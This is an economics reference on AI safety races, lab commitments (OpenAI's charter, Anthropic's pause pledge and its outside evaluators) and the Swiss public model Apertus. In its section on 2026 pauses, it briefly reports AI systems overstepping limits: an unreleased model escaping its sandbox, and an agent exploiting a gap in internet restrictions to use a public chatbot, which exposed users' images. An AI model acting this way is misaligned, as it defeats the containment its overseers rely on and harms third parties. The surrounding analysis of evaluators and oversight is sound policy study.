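A public firm's effect on prices applies to the race models only indirectly, through the value of winning. A safety-motivated lab might reduce that value by competing at low prices. In the version of the example where every lab loses as much from a catastrophe as it would gain from winning, halving the value of winning would slow two profit labs from 0.20 to 0.14. But the safety-motivated lab would need a product good enough to take customers from the leaders, and developing one could make the leaders hurry. Lower prices would also increase the use of AI, which is beneficial only if the harm doesn't grow with use.

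Delbono and Denicolò's result on research effort carries over better, since a profit-maximizing lab in the example also slows down when its only rival becomes safety-motivated. But they compared a public lab with a private lab in the same position, so their result supports replacing a profit-maximizing lab with a safety-motivated one, not adding another lab to the race. Poyago-Theotoky's model of easy imitation, in which a public firm does research that a private one would leave to others, is a closer match for safety research that anyone can copy. Whether that research makes AI safer depends on how much of the improvement the other labs offset by going faster.

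Free entry can undo a safety-motivated lab's effect, much as it returns the price to its old level in a mixed oligopoly. Suppose a safe win is worth 1 and entering the race costs 0.22. Two profit labs can each expect 0.33 before that cost. If a third entered, each could expect only 0.20, so the third stays out. Now suppose one of the two becomes safety-motivated. Its caution makes the race more attractive, and a new profit lab could expect 0.26 before the entry cost. The new lab enters, so the safety-motivated lab faces two profit labs instead of one, and the risk rises from 19% back to 33%. This is less likely if entry is so expensive that no new lab could catch up in time.

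The results on leadership also apply to labs, and they have the same main weakness, which is that the leader later wants to break its commitment. Like a public firm that commits to a low output, a safety-motivated lab can do some good by committing to a low speed. But once two profit labs have settled on the speeds they would choose against a newcomer with a speed of 0.08, the newcomer could cut the risk from 32.7% to 31.9% by doubling its speed. Its rivals can foresee this, and if they do, they go faster from the start.

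In the output models, a government could solve this problem by giving the public firm some interest in profit, which made it produce less, but an interest in profit would make an AI lab go faster. To stay slow, the lab would need to mind causing a catastrophe itself more than it minds a rival causing one, or it would need owners or rules that could stop it from speeding up. This is why it matters how labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic have bound themselves to their missions.

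## The missions of OpenAI and Anthropic as commitments, 2015 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want advanced AI to benefit humanity. A stated goal like this changes what rivals do only if they can see it, believe it and expect it to be hard to abandon.

### Why rivals might ignore a mission

In the earlier race example, a faster lab is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose one of two labs is safety-motivated, but its profit-maximizing rival isn't sure of that. (This extension is again an illustration built for this reference.)

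| Chance the rival gives that the lab is safety-motivated | Rival's speed | Safety-motivated lab's speed | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 | 0.14 | 27.6% |
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.12 | 23.2% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 0.10 | 19.6% |
| 100% | 0.23 | 0.09 | 18.8% |

The lab has the same aim in every row, but the risk falls by about a third as the rival comes to believe that the lab has it.

A profit-maximizing lab would also like its rival to believe it is motivated by safety, because the rival would then slow down and the lab's expected gain would rise from 0.33 to 0.40. Announcing a mission is therefore weak evidence of having one. To convince a skeptical rival, a lab has to do something that would make a profit-maximizing lab lose more than it could gain by pretending. Here that gain is 0.07, about a fifth of what the lab otherwise expects from the race.

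A lab could also write caution into its managers' contracts. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that a contract can't influence rivals who can't see it if everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of employing a manager, and that the owner and the manager have the same preferences over income and effort. Rivals can then work out that the owner would gain by secretly writing a contract that serves its own interests, so they ignore whatever it claims to have written. A public contract has a similar weakness if the two sides can quietly renegotiate it, much as a minister can overrule a public firm's manager.

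Katz thinks that his conditions typically fail, and that terms written for ordinary reasons can then commit the firm as a side effect. For example, a lab that recruits researchers by promising to be careful may lose them if it breaks the promise. (The application to AI labs is an inference.)

Rivals also have to see what the lab does. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight errors in observing a leader's move eliminate the advantage of moving first. In the baseline example, a public leader makes 3.57 units so that its rival will make 2.14. Suppose the rival's report of the leader's output is occasionally wrong. If the rival is sure that the leader makes 3.57 units, it will dismiss a report of 4 as a mistake and still make 2.14. The leader can then make more without the rival cutting its output, so the rival has no reason to be sure in the first place.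 The firms end up making 4 units and 2, the same as if they had moved at the same time.

This may be too pessimistic. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that if firms can randomize and observation errors are small, there is always an equilibrium close to the leader's preferred outcome. *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, an experiment that varied the quality of second movers' information, found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players. So making a lab's conduct easier to observe may be worthwhile even if rivals never see it perfectly.

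### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In its 2018 charter, it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

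In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues, this was a promise to have no enmity toward a careful rival. It could also have given a careless rival a reason to become careful, since only a careful one would get the help. But OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and didn't name anyone else to judge who qualified. It also argued in the charter that it had to be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocacy alone wouldn't be enough. So rivals could expect OpenAI to race until someone was close to winning, and had to trust it to stop then.

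In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm to raise money and capped its investors' returns. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explains that the cap was meant to remove the incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophic. This idea is consistent with the race models, in which labs slow down when winning is worth less. But an early investor who put in $10 million would gain from every extra dollar of return up to $1 billion, so the cap would reduce the incentive to race only if OpenAI was already extremely successful.

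The cap ended in October 2025, when OpenAI turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. Its directors have to balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the company's board. A rival trying to predict OpenAI's behavior therefore has to predict what the foundation's directors will tolerate.

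OpenAI has often changed its official mission statement. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company removed the word "safely" as part of its restructuring. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) traces the change to the 2024 version, a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The wording may have had no effect on safety work, but a rival would be unwise to base its plans on a statement that OpenAI revises every year or two.

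OpenAI also dropped its more specific promise to step aside. Euronews (2026) reported that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer included it. In a blog post that month, Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" and said the solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody had the ring, which is a different aim from letting a careful lab win.

OpenAI was able to withdraw the promise, with no obvious consequences for itself, just as the promise was becoming relevant. By April 2026 it had a strong rival, Anthropic, that described itself as safety-conscious, which was close to the case the promise was meant for. OpenAI didn't necessarily break the promise, because it could still have argued that Anthropic wasn't near enough to AGI or wasn't careful enough.

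### Anthropic's case for joining the race

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. It later created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can appoint some of the company's directors. The trust looks like an answer to the problem of renegotiation, since the trustees have no financial stake in the company and so don't profit from speed.

The trust's power has limits. Anthropic filed to go public in 2026 with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concluded that the founders will largely run the company through a special class of share, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. The trust would take control once enough founders had left. Public shareholders have no say in how the company is run, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help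 humanity* (2026).

This arrangement protects Anthropic from shareholders who want it to go faster, but it doesn't protect the mission from the founders, so rivals still have to judge whether the founders will keep their word. Outside shareholders could help a public firm keep its output down, but a cautious AI lab needs someone who can object to going faster.

Anthropic justifies building powerful AI by arguing that its presence makes the whole industry safer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 essay by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026), describes the founding idea that a careful company could lower the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". Other labs could adopt its safety techniques, and they would copy its responsible practices to compete for staff. Amodei tells recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose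 Anthropic. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media have similar effects, he writes, but less often.

He calls this a "race to the top", and admits that although being ahead gives a company more influence on the others, it also speeds up the field.

In the earlier example, adding a safety-motivated lab to two profit-maximizing ones left the risk almost unchanged, so even a small improvement in rivals' practices could make Anthropic's entry reduce the risk overall. But rivals would have to become less willing to take risks, because they could use better safety techniques to go faster.

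In its original 2023 safety policy, Anthropic pledged to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This change is defensible, because one lab's caution makes nobody safer in Polborn's model. But a lab loses the most by pausing when the race is close, and Anthropic removed the commitment for that case. A rival a month or two behind would learn little from the new policy about what Anthropic would do under pressure.

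### Did one lab's restraint lead to another's?

Both companies held back in 2026, but most of the evidence is too weak to show that one lab's restraint spread to the other.

OpenAI paused first. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported in August that the company had stopped frontier training efforts and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch, connects the September pause to another series of incidents. In one, an agent found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and used a public chatbot, which exposed users' images.

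That month OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship model, after it did worse in safety tests, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). A profit-maximizing lab might have done all of this, since agents that break into other companies' systems are bad for business. These decisions show that OpenAI will stop when its own models misbehave, but not that it responds to a rival's caution.

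The clearest case of matching began on 12 September, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress and committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators". These are outsiders with employee-like access who check whether the company follows its stated safety practices and report incidents. He made this commitment without waiting for other labs, but wanted limits on the pace of progress to be coordinated. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would also take on evaluators.

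OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks beforehand, so it may have been ready to move anyway. An evaluator doesn't slow a lab down, so the part of the plan that OpenAI copied was the one that reduced its speed the least.

Other companies offered less. Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That could make a race harder to observe without slowing it. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the supporters. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It had probably trained most or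 all of them before anyone called for a slowdown, so the releases don't show what Google did afterwards.

According to ETV Bharat, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns. Leaving each company to decide whether to slow down is risky if the company pays for only part of the harm its models do.

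Anthropic later took its most expensive step, postponing pretraining (the long first stage of building a model) for its next frontier model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay, and adds that Anthropic had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models. The delay is a better test of commitment to a mission than OpenAI's pauses, because Anthropic was not reacting to an accident.

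A few hours after Amodei announced the details on 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control, and asked every frontier lab to make the same commitment. OpenAI didn't announce a delay to match Anthropic's. By early December the labs had matched each other's language and some of each other's transparency, but no lab had clearly slowed down because a rival had.

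### How much the 2026 pledges cost

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued and made up for some of the lost time.

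A critical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, questions whether the delay cost much. Anthropic released new versions of two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The share price rose by about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but a stock index was adding the company that day and some funds had to buy the shares. The rise doesn't show whether investors thought the delay was expensive.

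The same post points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date. But Anthropic's October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, the claim is more believable there than it would be in an essay. This is also an example of what Katz described, since Anthropic had to write the prospectus to sell shares, and the securities laws that protect investors happen to make the disclosure credible to rivals too.

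Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate, and imagines that self-improving AI might need six more generations to become dangerous. Over six generations, a 14-day wait would add 84 days, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment and exempts safety research, so a new model could immediately start work on anything the company classified as safety.

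### What evaluators can see

OpenAI complained in its November statement that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. If that is true, it can't reliably match a rival's restraint even if it wants to. Embedded evaluators could help by telling each lab what the others are doing.

Anthropic went first, and by mid-October it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR has no access to customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR can challenge these publicly without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought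 significant control over what evaluators could publish, and the labs still choose who evaluates them.

METR's November report shows what this access can and can't achieve. According to Tech Trenches, the report found that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before inside Anthropic, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic probably didn't want its rivals to read that while it was asking them to slow down, so its publication is evidence of METR's independence. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that the labs aren't giving the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to hide.

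Evaluators may be most useful for checking simple facts, such as when a training run started or whether a model worked on its successor during the 14-day wait. Rivals would learn whether a lab had kept its promise without learning how it built its models.

OpenAI's preferred measure for a common limit is harder to check. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs agree not to exceed a shared level of capability until they can monitor their models better. One metric he suggested was *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower scores are better, and OpenAI reported about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on a logarithmic scale. But OpenAI measured this on its own private code, which outsiders can't test, and Pachocki concedes that the results are hard to compare between labs. Perplexity also doesn't capture improvements made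 after pretraining. Labs that agreed to such a limit could easily disagree about whether anyone had exceeded it.

### Two readings of the same record

The labs see the events of 2026 as an example of how a race to the top should work. Anthropic proposed evaluators, OpenAI promised to follow, and within three months both were asking for common limits that would apply to themselves. On this view, a lab that had stayed out of the race could have made the same proposals, but its rivals would have had less reason to respond. If several companies were going to build powerful AI anyway, it was better for one of them to argue for restraint.

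Critics see Anthropic as an extra competitor. thezvi argues that by racing toward superintelligence, Anthropic leads others to race, and that the safety standard it pulls them toward is still far too low. David Hsu, a business professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, says the company is asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety. On this reading, OpenAI's promise to step aside and Anthropic's pledge to pause both disappeared once keeping them might have meant falling behind competitors. The promises that remain are short or let the lab decide when it has done enough.

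The critics have the stronger argument about old pledges, because both companies made specific promises about how they would behave near the end of a race and withdrew them as the end got closer. The labs have a fair reply on the 2026 pauses, since some of these caused real delays and a company that cared only about its position would have looked for a gesture that slowed it down less. The dispute about Anthropic's entry is much harder to settle, because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

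The public genome project moved its target dates after Celera appeared. In the same way, internal schedules from AI labs could show whether a release by Anthropic led OpenAI or Google to bring forward their training runs and shorten their safety tests. If it did, Anthropic's presence sped up the race. If rivals kept to their dates but adopted Anthropic's safety practices, that would strengthen the case that it sets norms. Evaluators could record the planned dates in advance so that no lab could rewrite them later.

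Amodei's claim about recruits is also testable. Researchers could ask people who turned down other labs which practices influenced their decision, then check whether those labs later adopted the practices, and whether they did so faster than for practices no recruit had mentioned. The researchers would need to exclude changes that followed a lab's own accident or a new law, since those would have happened without Anthropic.

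Anthropic's effect also depends on where its people and money would otherwise have gone. If most of its early researchers would have worked on capabilities at OpenAI or Google, Anthropic partly replaced a less careful effort. If its success instead drew in investors and engineers who would have stayed out of frontier AI, it added to the race. Surveys of early employees and investors could give a rough answer, though people who joined for the mission may misjudge what they would have done if the company had not existed.

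The labs' lobbying is further evidence, because a binding law is harder to reverse than a pledge. Amodei wants a government agency to be able to block dangerous models. But according to Tech Trenches, a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in October would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. A lab that wants rivals to believe in its restraint should be willing to support the stricter version in Congress, even if that law would slow the lab more than its rivals.

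Anthropic's delay provides a smaller test in January 2027. The company has promised to extend the delay if its safety and security work isn't good enough. If it did so while Google or OpenAI was pulling ahead, and its evaluators confirmed that training hadn't begun, it would be doing what its February policy no longer required. Starting on time would be harder to interpret. The work might be finished, but only someone who had seen the standard in advance could tell.

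## State-backed AI models as public competitors, 2022 to 2026

A government that doesn't want to rely on private labs' promises can fund its own AI model. In September 2025, Switzerland's two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and its national supercomputing center, CSCS, released a language model called Apertus (Latin for "open"). Anyone may download it, change it and sell services based on it.

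A public firm puts pressure on its rivals only if their customers might switch to it. Apertus is neither good enough nor cheap enough for most customers to switch, so it puts little pressure on private firms, even though a free public product alongside paid private ones looks like a mixed oligopoly.

### What Switzerland paid for

The Swiss AI Initiative, the research program behind Apertus, began in December 2023 with a grant of 20 million Swiss francs and more than 10 million hours on GPUs, the chips that train AI models. The grant covers 2025 to 2028, according to the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. Stino, in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Schweiz*, cites Swiss press reports that the main training run cost about 7 million francs, not counting the salaries of more than 100 scientists. The publicly funded supercomputer, Alps, cost 100 million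 francs.

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) trained Apertus on text from 1,811 languages, using up to 4,096 GPUs. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The team also published the training data and code. Most models that companies call open, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, come with the parameters but not the full training data.

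Apertus 1.5 followed in July 2026 and can also handle images and, experimentally, speech. ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026) report that by then the Swiss canton of Ticino was using Apertus to translate sensitive government documents, and a Basel news site was using it to search years of parliamentary transcripts. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports more than four million downloads, but the project's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knew of only about 70 outside deployments.

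### What Apertus is for

The team calls Apertus a model for the public good, which sounds like welfare maximization. The team's more specific aims are openness, coverage of neglected languages and independence from foreign suppliers. Imanol Schlag, one of its leaders, says Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

The team does take account of some people whom a profit-maximizing lab might ignore. It left out text from websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, including text collected before they opted out. It also trained the model to be less likely to repeat its sources word for word. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, Singapore's national AI program, told Swissinfo that full openness rules out some data and so reduces performance. Part of Apertus's weakness as a product may therefore come from a broader view of welfare. A working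 model trained under these rules might also help a regulator who wanted to impose them on everyone, although this influence would not come through competition.

Independence is easier to explain as insurance. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* reports Schlag's argument that access to foreign AI isn't guaranteed, and gives the example of Anthropic blocking Claude in June 2026 because of American export controls. To use made-up numbers, suppose foreign models are worth 100 a year to a country, and a public model would be worth 60 if it had to replace them. If there is a 5% chance each year of losing access, the public model is worth 3 a year as a fallback even if nobody uses it in the meantime, a benefit that user counts don't measure.

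The insurance is incomplete because Apertus's training code builds on software from the American chipmaker Nvidia. CSCS's director, Thomas Schulthess, argues in Netzwoche's *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026) that a country can be digitally sovereign but not autonomous.

### Public models, public computing and state shareholdings

Governments can support AI without offering a model to users. The Swiss AI Initiative also gives other researchers free time on the Alps supercomputer. In 2026, EPFL invited applications for one-year projects. Applicants could request more than 500,000 GPU hours and, in exceptional cases, up to 200,000 francs. The initiative's first 10 million GPU hours would have covered at most 20 projects of that size.

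Other public supercomputers have played a similar role. The BigScience research collaboration used a French public machine to train BLOOM, an open multilingual model released in 2022. The developers of EuroLLM, a smaller European model, used supercomputers that the EU helps to fund.

This kind of support works like a research subsidy. The Swiss grants are for work that the recipients will publish, which resembles Lee and Muminov's proposal to subsidize only firms that share their results. But Switzerland also trains its public model, Apertus, on the same computer, which leaves less time for outside projects. Lavrovsky acknowledges that people disagree about how to divide the time.

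AI Singapore adapted Apertus, along with other models, to Southeast Asian languages for its SEA-LION project. Teo says AI Singapore chose Apertus partly because researchers can check exactly what data it was trained on. Singapore got much of the benefit of a public model without paying to train one from scratch. Swiss taxpayers paid for research that also helps people abroad, which a government that counted only domestic welfare would have less reason to fund.

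A state can also own shares in a private firm. The Swiss government has long been the majority shareholder of Swisscom, the country's largest telecommunications company, which helped pay for Apertus and sells access to it. A shareholding doesn't add a competitor, so it matters mainly if the state uses its votes to make the company pursue something besides profit.

### Is Apertus close enough to its rivals?

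Liip, a Zurich digital agency, runs two versions of a chatbot that answers questions about the city, one using Apertus and the other an OpenAI model. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* (2026) compares them before and after both got a new model. The OpenAI version moved to GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family.

| Measure | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.6 Luna |
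|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers to real users | 40% | 59% | 70% | 87% |
| How well answers stick to the sources, from 0 to 1 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Average score on 20 test questions, out of 6 | 4.40 | 4.70 | 4.90 | 5.15 |
| The same test without "Who are you?" | 4.47 | 4.63 | 4.84 | 5.37 |

Liip concludes that the gap is closing. In the 20-question test, it narrowed from 0.50 points to 0.45, but only because Luna got the lowest possible score on the question asking in German who it was. Without that question, the gap doubles from 0.37 to 0.74. (The last row is recalculated from Liip's scores.) The figures from real users are better evidence, and they show the gap in good answers narrowing slightly, from 30 percentage points to 27.

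The test is also somewhat unfair to Apertus, because the two chatbots use different software to find relevant documents. When Apertus couldn't name Zurich's mayor, Liip blamed the search software for not supplying a page with the name.

Price is a bigger problem. The Apertus model is free, but Liip found that running it costs about four times as much per token (a word or part of one) as using Luna. To limit the bill, Liip gives Apertus half as much source material per question, which may make its answers worse. OpenAI could therefore charge much more than it does now before customers would save money by switching to Apertus.

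Some customers have other reasons to switch. Ticino's migration office handles confidential personal documents in several languages, so it might accept a higher price or weaker answers in exchange for control over its data. Artificialy, a Ticino AI company, often prefers Apertus for translating sensitive documents or translating between Switzerland's national languages. Its head of deep learning, Damiano Binaghi, says the company doesn't do this out of charity.

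Even these customers have alternatives to Apertus other than OpenAI, since they could run Llama or Qwen on their own servers. Swissinfo reports that open-weight models of similar size are well ahead of Apertus in programming, mathematics and reasoning. For many customers, these models are a better fallback than Apertus, and they would limit what private labs can charge even if Apertus disappeared. Apertus adds the most for buyers who need to know what data a model was trained on, or who work in languages that other models handle badly.

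Private labs are therefore unlikely to have changed their prices because of Apertus. Liip compared prices at a single point in time, so its figures can't show whether Apertus changed them. OpenAI released Luna two weeks before Apertus 1.5 came out, so Luna wasn't a reaction to that version. A better test would compare how private suppliers' prices for Swiss public bodies change after each Apertus release with how their prices change for similar bodies in countries where Apertus has few users. Researchers could use the same comparison to see whether suppliers began to disclose more about their training data or safety tests.

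The effect on private companies that don't train their own models is clearer. Apertus is a free input for them, so it probably brings in more private business than it crowds out. More than ten providers offer it, including Swisscom and the hosting company Infomaniak, and the Swiss company Proton lets users choose it in its AI assistant.

### The case for a public option and the case against

Joshua Tan leads the Public AI Inference Utility, which runs Apertus for people outside Switzerland. In *Apertus* (EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS, 2025), he calls the model proof that AI can be "a form of public infrastructure like highways, water, or electricity". The comparison works well for uses that depend on openness. For example, a hospital or newspaper can build on Apertus knowing that nobody can withdraw the version it has downloaded.

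The highway comparison is weaker on pace, because a highway is still useful after ten years while a language model goes out of date quickly. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, which likes Apertus, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at its release, a gap he calls "enormous in a sector that advances every three months". Catching up would take more computing power and money, and the team would have to keep spending to stay level.

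According to Blick, Apertus 2.0 will be the largest model the team can train on its own infrastructure, and it should appear in early 2027. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) promises it "in months, not years". If private labs continue to train larger models on larger computers, a public team that already uses all its computing capacity can keep up only by using that capacity more efficiently.

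Critics of a public option also worry about political control, since a government that pays for a chatbot might want to influence its answers about the government. Apertus offers some protection because its developers publish a charter of the values they train it to follow, and outsiders can inspect the training data and make their own version of the model. A closed government chatbot would need some other safeguard, such as an independent board.

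The usual objection that public firms crowd out private ones is weaker in Switzerland, because the leading private labs are foreign. Giving away a public AI model could make imports cheaper, as selling below cost does in the earlier economic models, but only if the public model could take customers from foreign labs.

For the same reason, Apertus has little effect on the safety race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer can sometimes improve matters by entering, but they assume that developer is competing to build AGI first. Private labs have no reason to speed up or slow down because of a model two years behind theirs. A government that wanted to influence the race would need a much larger program, and would then risk making the race worse.

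### When a crowded public service helps a private seller

A free public service with limited capacity can lead a private seller to raise its price, even if the public service is just as good. *Luck Out or Outpay?* (Mekonnen, 2026) studies a private monopolist competing with a public service that holds a lottery when too many people want it. Buyers must choose one or the other. Every buyer the monopolist turns away joins the lottery and makes it harder to win, so the remaining buyers will pay more for a product they are certain to get.

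In Mekonnen's example, a quarter of buyers value the product at 1, half value it at 4, and a quarter value it at 11. Without a public option, a monopolist with no costs charges 4 and sells to three-quarters of them. The government then opens a free service that can supply a quarter of all buyers, which would be just enough for those who couldn't afford the private price.

But the people who value the product at 4 were paying 4 and gaining nothing, so they also want the free service. The monopolist would have to cut its price to 2 to keep half of them. It earns more by giving them all up and raising its price to 7.33 for the buyers who value the product most. Three-quarters of the buyers now compete for the free service, and only one in three gets it. Consumer surplus falls from 1.75 to 1.67, so the public option leaves buyers as a group worse off.

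The next table extends the example to other capacities. Mekonnen gives the results for 0% and 25%, and the others were calculated for this report.

| Share of all buyers the free service can supply | Private price | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.00 | 1.75 |
| 2% | 3.68 | 2.01 |
| 5% | 10.27 | 0.33 |
| 25% | 7.33 | 1.67 |
| 50% | 3.67 | 3.33 |

A very small free service helps buyers slightly, because the monopolist would rather cut its price a little than lose half of the market. When the free service can supply 5% of all buyers, the monopolist stops trying to keep those customers and more than doubles its price. They turn to the free service, which can supply only one in fifteen of them. Buyers are better off than they were without the free service only if it supplies more than about 26% of all buyers.

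The jump is sudden because the example has only three kinds of buyers. Mekonnen proves that if valuations are spread smoothly and fairly standard conditions hold, people who rely on the free service always gain when it expands. People who buy privately may gain or lose. If valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the private price falls steadily as the free service grows, so everyone gains.

Competition between private firms also weakens the effect. With two private firms and a public capacity of 25%, the high price of 7.33 is still possible, but so is a price of about 1.63. With three, the high price is no longer possible, because each firm would gain by selling to the middle group. The price is then about 1.39, far below the 4 that the firms would charge without a public option. These figures extend Mekonnen's example to firms that choose quantities, and leave out cases where private firms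 earn nothing. Several companies sell advanced AI models, so any one of them would find it hard to profit from crowding a public service.

Limited computing power doesn't by itself create the problem for Apertus either. It restricts how good a model the Swiss team can train, but once the model is public, any company with suitable computers can run it. If one free website is full, users can pay another provider. Mekonnen shows that a private seller can't spoil an alternative that many firms supply at a constant cost, and that this cost caps the private price. For Apertus, the cap is currently too high to matter, because running the model costs several times what OpenAI charges for Luna. If chips became so scarce that higher demand made hosting more expensive, a private lab could again gain by sending customers to Apertus.

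Users of a chatbot also don't have to choose in advance, since someone who finds a free public chatbot busy can open a private one a minute later. Mekonnen considers this case too, and finds that the private price then doesn't depend on the size of the free service. In the example with a capacity of 25%, the price would stay at 4, and consumer surplus would rise from 1.75 to 2.56, with the gain going to the people the public service reached.

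The problem is more likely with a closed public model that only the government runs, especially if users have to commit to one supplier. A school system that builds its teaching software around a free public model can't easily move to a private one whenever the public servers are full. If only one private company offered a comparable service, it could raise its price and leave poorer schools to share the public one. A government could reduce that risk by letting other companies run its model, as the Swiss do, or by guaranteeing schools enough capacity before they commit.
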